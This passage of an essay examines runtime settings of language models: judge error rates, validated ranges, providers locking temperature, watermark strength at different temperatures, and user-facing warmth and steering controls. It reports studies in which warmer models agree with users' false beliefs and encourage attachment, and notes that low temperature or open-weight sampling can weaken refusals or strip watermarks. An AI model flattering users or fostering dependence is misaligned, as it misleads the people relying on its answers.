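Now suppose that a higher temperature makes the tutor's style odder, so the judge flags 6 per cent of good replies, while the tutor's real failure rate stays the same. The reported rate rises to 6.8 per cent. A developer who corrects it with the old error rates will get 4.4 per cent and wrongly conclude that the tutor fails four times as often as before. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that allows the error rates to differ between kinds of output. Anyone testing a range of settings needs to check a sample of the judge's verdicts at each end of the range, including some verdicts on replies that it passed.

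Judges have runtime settings too. One of Larsen's two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave different labels to the two replies in 3.6 per cent of identical pairs from Qwen 2.5. Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision on 81 requests at T = 0, but the judge alone caused at least 9 of these apparent changes. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) set every judge's temperature to 0 but left most judges' reasoning settings at the provider's default, which the provider can change.

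### What a validated range should record

A validated range is the set of values at which someone has tested a model's behaviour against stated requirements. For the maths tutor, "temperature 0.3 to 0.9" is a validated range only if it comes with those requirements and evidence that the tutor met them. The table shows what a short report might contain.

| Item | Example for the maths tutor |
| --- | --- |
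| System tested | Exact model version, system prompt, safety filters and any backup model |
| Range | Temperature 0.3 to 0.9, with top-p fixed at 0.95 and effort at medium |
| Requirements | Full solutions in under 5% of replies, maths errors in under 1% |
| Trials | 1,000 pupils' questions at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with three replies to each |
| Results | Failures at each temperature, with upper limits, and the worst topic as well as the average |
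| Judge | Model, prompt and settings, with teachers' checks of 200 replies at each temperature |
| Assumptions | Temperatures between the tested values behave like their neighbours |
| Not tested | Questions in other languages, conversations of more than 20 messages |
| Reasons to retest | A new model version, system prompt or filter |

The first row needs the most care. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved a recent Claude model's handling of harmful requests. A developer who uses the model without those instructions can't count on that improvement.

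The model that answers can also differ from the one under test. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards intercepted some testers' prompts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed these prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, while developers using the model directly got a refusal unless they had turned on a backup. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search for it. Two scores for "Claude Fable 5" could therefore come from different combinations of models.

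#### What published results say about settings

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and, in recent cards, some of the settings they used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally gave max as the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high. Testing only at max would therefore have understated what the model could do.

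Digital Applied (2026) reports that most of the card's coding scores came from maximum effort and default sampling, averaged over five trials. On FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test, Fable 5 scored about 11.5 per cent at low effort and 30.9 per cent at max. A customer who chooses low effort to save money should expect little more than a third of the best score. The card is useful because it gives results at several effort levels, but the label "default sampling" is less useful because readers have to find out what the default was on the day of the test.

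Independent test reports can also omit the values of some settings. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a temperature of 1, maximum effort and a limit of 128,000 output tokens, but gives top-p and top-k only as "Default". Its report on the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives the temperature as "Default" too.

The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". "Settings" here probably means the situations in which the model works, but the warning applies equally to runtime settings.

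Academic safety tests usually report the temperature but often use only one. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tested 18 models at temperature 0 to separate their decisions from random variation. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) also used 0 where possible and the provider's default elsewhere. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used the recommended settings for open-weight models and temperature 0 for closed models without a recommendation.

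Testing at T = 0 makes studies easier to repeat and is reasonable for comparing models. However, Larsen found refusals to be most stable at that setting, and many products run at higher temperatures. A developer who follows Google's advice to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 can't assume that a refusal rate measured at 0 will hold.

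## Whether providers should fix the settings for developers

A provider can ensure that a model runs at the settings it was tested with by allowing developers only one value for each setting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all moved toward this since 2024 with temperature, top-p and top-k. On many of their newer models, the provider decides how random the wording is, though developers can choose how much the model reasons.

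### How developers lost the sampling settings

OpenAI was the first provider to fix these settings. When it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it set temperature and top-p to 1 and didn't let developers change them. A thread on its developer forum, *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*, quotes the documentation. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer tried a temperature of 0.1 and posted the error message, "Only the default (1) value is supported."

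Some later OpenAI models accept a custom temperature, but only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't change the temperature on those two.

These rules are hard to follow because the default effort level also changes between models. According to a post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature in a request that doesn't mention reasoning, and GPT-5.5 rejects it. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another developer asked for a table of which models accept which combinations.

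Anthropic began with a partial limit. Some newer Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.6, returned an error if a request set both temperature and top-p, as lbesenyei reported in *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's Opus models reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, as does Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, can also return an error. Rejecting these settings broke some software that sent a temperature automatically. *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* describes this problem in Cursor, a code editor, when it accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

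Google first removed the temperature control from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Developers could still send a temperature from their own code. A reply in the Google forum thread *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio* called the removal "working as intended". The same thing happened with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as developers noted in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*.

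Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026, went further. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the service ignores custom values and lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Google applied the change to all its later models and said future generations would return an error instead. Gemini 4 Argon, generally available since 13 October 2026, falls under that policy, though the July announcement didn't specify which generation would start returning errors.

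### What developers get instead

The main replacement is effort, the setting whose default Anthropic changed in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, with high as the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists six, including "none". Google calls the setting the thinking level and introduced it with Gemini 3 (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). The default is medium on Gemini 3.6 Flash and minimal on the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

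Temperature changes the odds of each token, while effort changes how many tokens the model uses to work on an answer. Effort has its own trade-off between adherence and quality. Anthropic reports that at low and medium effort, Opus 4.7 does what the developer asked and no more, but may think too little about moderately complex tasks. At max effort, Opus 5 can overthink simple ones. A maths tutor at low effort might therefore keep to its guiding questions and miss a mistake in the pupil's working.

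OpenAI also offers a verbosity setting, which controls the default length of a reply and can be low, medium or high. Explicit instructions override it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, though their length may vary. Anthropic tells developers to control length through the prompt, because lowering the effort on Opus 5 reduces the reasoning without reliably shortening the reply.

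For everything else, the providers recommend prompting. Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output use a system instruction with explicit rules. The table compares these replacements with what developers used sampling settings for.

| Developer's aim | Replacement | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More careful answers | Higher effort | Little, apart from the extra cost |
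| Shorter or longer replies | Verbosity or the prompt | Little, since temperature never set length directly |
| Replies in a fixed format | Structured outputs, which hold the reply to a set format | Control over the content |
| Much the same answer each time | Explicit rules in the prompt | A way to reduce the remaining randomness |
| Varied answers | Several different prompts | A way to vary the answer without varying the request |
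| Research across temperatures | None | The whole range outside the default |

Effort levels also mean different things on different models. A temperature of 0.7 applies the same formula to any model's logits, but Anthropic changed how many tokens each effort level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so it advises developers to test the levels again after upgrading. Some upgrades happen automatically. According to a notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. Carbon can use more tokens on complex tasks, so Google asks developers to review their thinking level first.

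### The case for fixing the settings

The argument for a fixed value has four premises:

1. The provider tuned and tested the model at the default.
2. At other values, the model's behaviour is worse or unknown.
3. Developers can't easily tell when it is worse.
4. Other controls meet developers' needs.

The first two premises support a recommended default. To overrule a developer who wants another value, a provider also needs the third premise. How much the developer loses by being overruled depends on the fourth.

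Reinforcement learning supports the first premise because it tunes a model on outputs sampled at particular temperatures. The amount of testing required supports the "unknown" half of the second. Five levels each for temperature, top-p and top-k give 125 combinations. At 300 trials each, testing them all takes 37,500 trials, compared with 300 for a single fixed combination. A provider has to repeat this for every new model and every requirement.

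Reasoning makes the second premise even more plausible, because a temperature applied to every token affects the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. A developer who lowers it to make the tutor's wording more consistent may also change how the tutor looks for errors in a proof. For example, small reasoning models are more likely to loop at low temperatures. However, there is little evidence that larger models get worse as the temperature varies between 0 and 1. With reasoning on, Grok-4.1's accuracy on olympiad problems hardly changed over that range.

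The third premise is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a new temperature raises a product's rate of serious errors from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A developer who checks 200 replies at the new setting has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no serious errors. In a service sending a million replies a day, the change would cause 4,000 extra serious errors daily. A provider can see patterns across many customers that no single developer could find in a small test.

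### Stated and suspected reasons

Providers have published little of this argument themselves. Google's main stated reason is its warning that Gemini 3 may loop or reason less well at low temperatures. Developers often want a temperature of 0 to get identical outputs, and Anthropic points out that it never guaranteed them. That doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the setting, because a low temperature can still make outputs more alike. In the o1 thread, a developer asked why OpenAI had chosen 1 and later asked again for someone from the company to respond, but got only other developers' guesses. A contributor to the GPT-5 thread wrote that there was "no justification to be found".

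Outsiders have proposed several explanations, most commonly that reinforcement learning makes a model fragile at temperatures it didn't train on. Another, from the o1 thread, is that the software changes the temperature at different stages of reasoning, so a single value set by the developer would interfere.

Some developers suspect that providers fix the temperature to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. At temperature 0, the competitor would see the model's most likely token at every step. Others think the reason is the cost of serving. Many providers speed up generation by having a small model propose the next few tokens and a large one accept or reject them. This can work at any temperature, but the speed depends on how often the large model accepts the proposed tokens, so a fixed temperature makes speed and cost easier to predict.

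OpenAI's rules fit the explanations based on reasoning better than the others. Its smaller GPT-6 models accept a custom temperature once the developer turns reasoning off. Distillation and serving costs would still be concerns then, although distillation may be a smaller one with no reasoning to copy. This evidence is indirect, and each company may have had several reasons.

### Watermarks in the random choices

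Watermarking gives providers a separate reason to control sampling. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see but software with the right key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company adopted one to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method.

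The method changes how the software makes its random choices. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. The software uses this seed to give every possible next token a series of scores, each 0 or 1, which look random to anyone without the key. In the paper's illustration, the software then draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first score wins each pair, with ties settled at random. The four winners are paired and compared on their second scores, and the last two on their third. The winner becomes the next token.

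To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should score higher. Averaged over all possible seeds, the watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged. When Google tested the method on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, the watermark did not significantly change how often users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down.

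The pattern can exist only where more than one next word is plausible. Suppose the tutor's next word is "What" with probability 0.8 or "Which" with probability 0.2, and the tournament has one round. If both candidates are the same word, the score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so the average is 0.75. The table shows the results at different temperatures.

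| T | Probability of "What" | Chance that the candidates differ | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 11% | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 32% | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.611 |

At T = 0 there is no watermark. At T = 0.5 the score exceeds 0.5 by only about a third as much as at T = 1, and detecting the watermark with the same confidence takes about eight times as much text. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments, which makes detection easier, but more rounds don't help when the model has only one token to choose from. Excluding unlikely tokens also weakens the watermark, and a top-k of 1 removes it. For the same reason, Anthropic expects a weaker watermark in code and factual passages, where often only one token is right.

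On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 now carried its watermark, but might not if a request set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 or later Opus models, on which developers can't change these settings.

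The watermark is for people other than the developer, which weakens the usual reply to a provider's concerns about quality, that developers can decide what is good enough for their own products. If the tutor's developer ran Sonnet 4.6 at 0.7 and a pupil had it write an essay, a teacher who later tested the essay might find no mark. The developer might not know the mark was missing, because Anthropic has so far opened its detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, researchers and educational bodies, and to selected businesses.

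Watermarking doesn't require one fixed temperature. Dathathri and colleagues designed their method to work at any temperature above 0, and a higher temperature normally strengthens the mark. A provider could set a minimum temperature, or add a notice to any reply that might be unmarked. Anthropic doesn't explain why its warning covers all non-default values, including higher ones. Perhaps older models' watermarking works reliably only with the default sampling software.

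Watermarking also doesn't explain the whole history. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature in 2024, long before the European rules took effect. Anthropic stopped accepting custom values four months before it announced its watermark and has not publicly linked the two decisions, though preparing for the watermark may have been part of its reason.

### What developers object to

The fullest set of objections is in *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an open letter that a developer posted on Google's forum after the release of Gemini 3.6 Flash. A table in the letter wrongly lists Gemini as the only major service without full sampling control. Anthropic had rejected custom values since April, and OpenAI restricted them on its reasoning models. The letter's arguments don't depend on the table, and most apply to all three companies.

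#### Different tasks

One objection to the first premise is that customers use the model for different tasks, even though the provider may have tuned it at the default. The letter recommends 0 to 0.2 for code, 0.1 to 0.3 for customer support and 0.8 to 1.2 for marketing copy. It also mentions game characters, whose dialogue should vary without becoming erratic.

The objection is right about the aims, but the letter offers no measurements to support its numbers. Most studies have found that average accuracy changes little between temperatures of 0 and 1. The claim that code needs a temperature of 0 to be reproducible is also too strong, since hosted models' outputs can vary even at 0. Variety is a better argument against fixing the setting, because it does change with temperature. A fixed value of 1.0 may suit a maths tutor but make a company-naming product's suggestions too repetitive.

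#### Developers' own tests

Many developers test their settings, which weakens the third premise. Some contributors to the GPT-5 thread had moved back to GPT-4.1, an older model, because they couldn't get reliable enough behaviour from the newer models. They may have been wrong about the cause, but they had compared the models on their own work, which the provider usually can't do.

Providers already rely on developers to do this kind of testing for effort. Anthropic tells developers moving to Opus 5 to run a new sweep of effort levels on their own tests. OpenAI recommends comparing the current level with the one below it on representative tasks. If developers can be trusted to find the right effort level, they can probably learn something useful about temperature too.

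A provider can test all five or six effort levels before release, while temperature and truncation can be combined in thousands of ways. The provider could still offer temperature as three named levels with fixed truncation settings. At 300 trials per level, testing would take 900 trials instead of 37,500, and each level would come with test results. Developers would still need to check for rare failures in their own products.

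#### What prompts can't do

A prompt changes the probabilities of different replies, but the software still draws one at random. Suppose clear instructions make the tutor ask a guiding question 95 per cent of the time, so that one reply in 20 breaks the rule. If we treat the kind of reply as a single choice, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds of following the rule from 19:1 to 361:1, and only about one reply in 360 breaks it. A better prompt might achieve the same, but the developer would have to find it by trial and error.

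Variety is harder to get from a prompt. Some developers run several copies of a model in parallel so that each can propose a different explanation. Suppose the model chooses the first of two plausible explanations 90 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of five copies proposes the second is 41 per cent. If a temperature of 2 applied to the whole choice, the first explanation's share would fall to 75 per cent, and the chance of seeing the second at least once would rise to 76 per cent.

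Temperature acts on each token, so it may change the wording without changing the idea. Dathathri and colleagues also note that training on human feedback can reduce the variety in a model's outputs, which limits how much variety a moderate temperature can restore. Some developers now add random variation to their prompts instead. Giving each copy a different starting point, such as "look for a hardware fault" or "suspect the data", may produce more useful variety than a higher temperature would. But the developer has to think of the starting points, and a good explanation might not fit any of them.

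#### Research

The letter argues that researchers need to know a model's settings to repeat a study, and need to change them to find where its safety behaviour fails. Google's published values for Gemini 3.6 Flash largely meet the first need for that model. Fixed settings may also make studies easier to compare, because every researcher using the model gets the same ones.

The second concern is harder to answer. Larsen's study of refusals at four temperatures would be impossible on a service that rejects or ignores the setting. Losing such studies would make it harder to understand why models fail and to predict what would happen if the provider changed the default. It matters less for judging the service itself, since customers can't use other temperatures either. Researchers could still find out which refusals are unstable by repeating the same request many times at the fixed setting.

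#### Values that a service silently ignores

How a provider fixes a setting also matters. If the service rejects the developer's value with an error, the software stops, sometimes without warning, but the problem is obvious. If the service ignores the value, the software keeps running and the developer may believe the setting still works. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer who wrote about Google's change, points out that a request can remain valid while the developer loses a control they expected to have.

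Suppose a developer compares temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash, using 200 questions that the model gets right about 80 per cent of the time. All three tests actually run at 1.0. If chance affects each answer independently, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 5 percentage points on average. The developer could easily conclude that one temperature is better, use it in the product and publish the result.

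Google's approach does let existing software keep working until the error arrives in a later generation. This gives developers time to update their code, but they can use that time only if they know about the change. The letter asks for three to six months' notice and a guide to equivalent controls. Every reply could also list the settings that the service actually applied. OpenAI already does something similar for a setting that controls how much earlier reasoning GPT-5.6 reuses, by reporting in the response which mode took effect.

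#### How far the objections go

The objections show that the four premises are much stronger in some cases than in others, but not that developers need unrestricted control. Fixing the temperature is easiest to defend while a model is reasoning, because temperature then affects hidden work and developers can still adjust quality through the effort setting. It is hardest to defend when reasoning is off and the developer wants varied text, since no other control can replace it. OpenAI's rule for its smaller GPT-6 models roughly follows this division. A provider could also give verified customers more freedom, as the letter proposes.

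### What open-weight models change

A provider can fix a setting only on its own service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can apply any temperature, truncation method, guidance scale or steering vector. The company that released the model can recommend settings but can't enforce them. If it locks the temperature on its hosted version, another company can serve the same model without the lock.

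Developers who care enough about sampling can therefore switch to another model. One person who replied to the letter had begun moving projects to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because its service still accepted temperature and top-p. This option limits how well a fixed setting can prevent deliberate misuse, because someone looking for a temperature that weakens refusals can use a model without the restriction. A fixed setting can still prevent accidents among the many developers who stay with a hosted service and would otherwise copy a bad value from an old project.

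Watermarks have the same limit. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, because the people running them control the sampling software. A missing watermark therefore can't show that a person wrote the text, even if the largest providers strictly control their own settings.

Leaving also creates more work for the developer. If the company behind the maths tutor ran an open-weight model to get a lower temperature, it would have to choose the truncation settings, test refusals and accuracy at those values, and repeat the tests after every update. The new model might also be worse at maths. For a small company, the extra work and the risk of a weaker model could easily outweigh the benefit of controlling the temperature. A larger company that already tests its own models might decide the control is worth it.

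## Whether end users should control the settings

A developer who can change a runtime setting must also decide whether to let users change it. Developers who object to fixed settings argue that they know their tasks better than the provider does. Users can make the same argument against developers, since they know what they want from a reply. However, users rarely have the time or tools to test a setting, and some settings affect people who never use the product.

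### The case for user control

People want different things from the same model, so any default suits some of them badly. Suppose half the users of a travel assistant want luxury and the other half want to save money. A default halfway between the two recommends mid-priced hotels to everyone. Better testing can't solve this problem, because no single value suits both groups.

Defaults also tend to reflect the views of a small group. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies have typically aligned models using feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few developers and researchers. Hundreds of millions of people then use these models. The paper compares a shared default to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build best.

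Users also know what an output is for. Someone designing a poster may want the saturated colours that strong guidance produces, even though they would lower the image's score on an automatic quality measure. With pictures, the user can see straight away if a setting has made the result worse and move the slider back.

Some preferences are hard to put into words, and writing a good prompt takes skill. A person may recognise the right tone in a reply without being able to describe it. People also forget to mention things they take for granted. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman on a low income who tells a chatbot that she wants to treat herself and gets a suggestion for a Michelin-starred restaurant. A lasting preference for cheaper places would have kept the treat within her budget.

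### The Steerable Chatbots study

Bo and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and Google, tested whether users could express such preferences by controlling a steering coefficient. They made steering vectors for pairs of opposites, such as luxury and budget, and built three chatbots that each set the coefficient differently.

The slider design lets the user choose any value from −100 to 100 and change it during the conversation. In the calibration design, the user chooses the better of two replies generated at different strengths, and the system moves the strengths towards the preferred reply. If reply A uses −40, reply B uses 40 and the user slightly prefers B, A moves to 0. Two or three rounds usually settle the value before the conversation starts. The learning design has no visible control. The system estimates from each message whether the user is dissatisfied and in which direction,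 so a complaint that the gifts are too expensive moves the coefficient towards budget.

Before involving users, the team tested five open-weight models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. Steering changed the preferences expressed by all five, but text quality fell outside a certain range. For the cost preference, adding a written request significantly changed only Gemma 2 9B's replies. The team used that model in the study so that participants could still influence the chatbot by typing. With the other four, a slider set to luxury might have largely overridden a request for something cheap.

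Fourteen people used all three designs and a fourth chatbot that relied on prompts alone. They looked for gifts, planned a holiday, chose restaurants and found recipes, using a different chatbot for each task. Beforehand, they rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. To measure the preference expressed in a reply, Bo and colleagues compared its wording with Yelp reviews from each end of the scale, such as reviews of cheap and expensive places. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

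| Design | Coefficient and replies | User's stated preference and replies | Participants' favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts only | – | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning | 0.40 | 0.26 | 5 |

The slider has the clearest result, because its replies followed both the coefficient and the user's preference. Calibration matched preferences best (0.59), but its coefficient had almost no relationship to the replies. Participants may have corrected a bad calibration by typing what they wanted. For one person, calibration settled at 75 towards budget, but they then repeatedly asked for designer options. The match with preferences is therefore weak evidence that calibration finds the right value.

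The study's results are probably less certain than its statistics suggest, because the analysis appears to treat each reply as independent, even though replies in the same conversation come from the same person and often the same setting. The prompt-only chatbot was also a weak comparison, because it gave users no help in describing what they wanted. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend larger studies.

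Participants did not rate any of the steered chatbots significantly higher than the prompt-only one for satisfaction, perceived control or likelihood of future use, but they expected all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. The paper says that everyone gave a steered chatbot their highest rating for future use, but this is hard to reconcile with its own test. Among participants who rated their favourite and the prompt-only chatbot differently on that question, a quarter rated the prompt-only chatbot higher.

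The interviews help explain why no design won. People who liked the slider valued being in control, and some set one preference with it and typed the rest. People who liked the learning design found it more natural to talk and let the software adjust. One participant compared calibration to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking which of two lenses is clearer.

Each design also had drawbacks. One person doubted that the chatbot understood a number on the slider the way they did. The learning design displayed its estimate of the user's preference, which some found helpful and one found "judgy". Several wanted to be able to correct what the chatbot had inferred, and one wasn't sure they wanted it to remember their preferences at all.

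The study supports giving users a choice of controls more than it supports giving them access to the raw coefficient. The ends of the slider, −100 and 100, corresponded to the limits of a range that the researchers had already tested for quality. Users could choose any setting within that range, but couldn't reach the values that turn text into gibberish.

### What consumer products offer

ChatGPT lets users adjust its tone and formatting. OpenAI announced the controls on 19 December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI's current help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lists four characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can set each to More, Default or Less, and the choice applies to the current chat and new ones.

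A reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders. Three levels for each characteristic are less precise than sliders but much easier to test. The four characteristics still make 81 combinations. Users can also combine them with a personality, and Coursera's *What Is a ChatGPT Personality?* lists a default and seven alternatives, which brings the total to 648, not counting any instructions that users write themselves.

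OpenAI doesn't say whether these controls add instructions to the prompt or change the model's activations. According to the help page, ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style, and less warmth means a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness. This wording suggests that the controls add instructions, but a steering vector could produce similar results.

How a setting is implemented affects how much control users keep during a conversation. A user can usually counter an instruction about tone by typing another one, but steering is harder to override. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering for the experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, partly because they wanted each participant's chatbot to keep the same level of warmth.

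### Costs that users can't see

Objections to user control rest on three claims: users notice what they gain from a setting but not what they lose, their choices may not be good for them, and those choices may harm other people. Warmth is a good test of the first claim. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's characteristics as a way to adjust its "vibe" without changing its capabilities, and Coursera says the knowledge is essentially the same whichever personality a user chooses. Neither reports testing accuracy at the different settings.

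In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that warmth can make a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then tested the original and warmer models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

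Some questions came with a personal remark or a mistaken belief. For example, when a user said they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model sympathised and agreed. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
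| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

An increase of 7.4 points means about one more wrong answer in every 13 or 14 questions. A user would notice the friendlier tone in the first reply but could easily miss the extra errors. If the original model got 3 of 20 questions wrong, the warm one would get 4 or 5 wrong, and the user would have to check all 20 to find out. The problem can also go undetected in standard tests, as four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on both MMLU and a test of school maths.

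Two further experiments suggest that warmth itself was responsible. Training three of the models on cold, direct replies had effects ranging from a 3-point increase in error rates to a 13-point decrease. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the warmth training hadn't simply weakened the models' safeguards.

These models became warmer through training, so the main result doesn't show what a runtime setting would do. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing one, Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts to tell three of the original models to be warmer. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but when users stated false beliefs it fell by up to 12 points for Llama 70B and 14 for Qwen 32B. This result is more relevant if ChatGPT's warmth control works through instructions, although newer models may behave differently.

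The preprint's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), presented lower reliability as a general effect of warmth training, while the final version's title says only that such training *can* reduce accuracy. The final wording describes the evidence fairly, because real users may seldom disclose emotions while asking a factual question, and a company could train a model to be both warm and accurate.

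If a setting has a drawback that users can't see, the provider has reason to try disclosing it before taking the setting away. For a menu with three levels of warmth, the provider could measure accuracy at each level and show the results beside the menu. If "More" caused many extra medical errors, the provider could also switch to "Default" for medical questions.

### Choices that may not serve the user

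Even a well-informed user can choose something they later regret. Kirk and colleagues studied this possibility using a runtime setting. They steered Llama 3.1 70B to five levels, from cold and formal at −1 to very keen on building a relationship at +1. At the warmer levels, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five levels and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

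Participants rated the warmer models 7.4 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but no more helpful. They liked moderate warmth most, and the warmest model put them off. The warmer models' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

People who used the warmer models, however, showed more attachment. They were 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. After four weeks, the conversations had not measurably improved psychological or social health.

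Users who set the warmth on the first day would therefore choose when warmth was most appealing. They would also probably choose a moderate level, the level at which attachment was strongest. The product could ask them again after a few weeks, when the novelty had worn off.

The trial is limited evidence against user control. Participants didn't choose their own level, so it can't show what people would pick or whether they would change it later. The lack of a health benefit also doesn't mean the warmer models did harm, and adults often choose things because they enjoy them.

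Providers may choose no better than users. Companies often train models on people's immediate reactions, which Kirk and colleagues found to overstate how much people would like a warm model later. They also compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones showed more relationship-seeking behavior. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a coefficient of 0.28. A user who finds this too warm has good reason to want a Less option. Without one, they would be left with a default the provider may have chosen for its short-term appeal.

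The objection is stronger when a product exists to hold users to a goal. A maths tutor asks guiding questions because a pupil with homework due would often prefer the full solution. If the pupil can turn the questions off, the tutor will stop working when it is most needed. An adult revising alone may have a good reason to see the solution, such as checking finished work. The tutor could let that person choose a setting in advance and lock it until after an exam, so that they can't change it when they are most tempted to.

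### When other people bear the harm

A person's right to make their own mistakes doesn't justify a setting that harms someone else. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this problem for self-driving cars. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that sets whom a car protects when a deadly crash is unavoidable. It ranges from favouring people outside the car to favouring the passengers, with everyone counting equally in the middle.

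A more precise version gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and gives the rest to the other person. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying, then chooses the action with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, while going straight has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With equal weights, the results are 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the passenger's weight is 0.6, the results are 0.30 and 0.28, so the car goes straight.

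Extreme settings lead to worse choices. At a passenger weight of 0.95, the car would accept the certain death of a pedestrian to avoid a 10 per cent risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They propose that each legal system should set its own limit on how much passengers can favour themselves, and suggest that those who do so should pay more for insurance.

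#### The prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 that every car should have the same mandatory setting that minimises harm. Pan's slides *Autonomous cars* (2022) outline their numerical example. Two people are travelling in one car and one person in another. Suppose that everyone in one of the cars must die, and that either car is equally likely to make the decision. If both cars protect their own passengers, one or two people die with equal probability, for an average of 1.5 deaths. If both minimise deaths, only one person dies.

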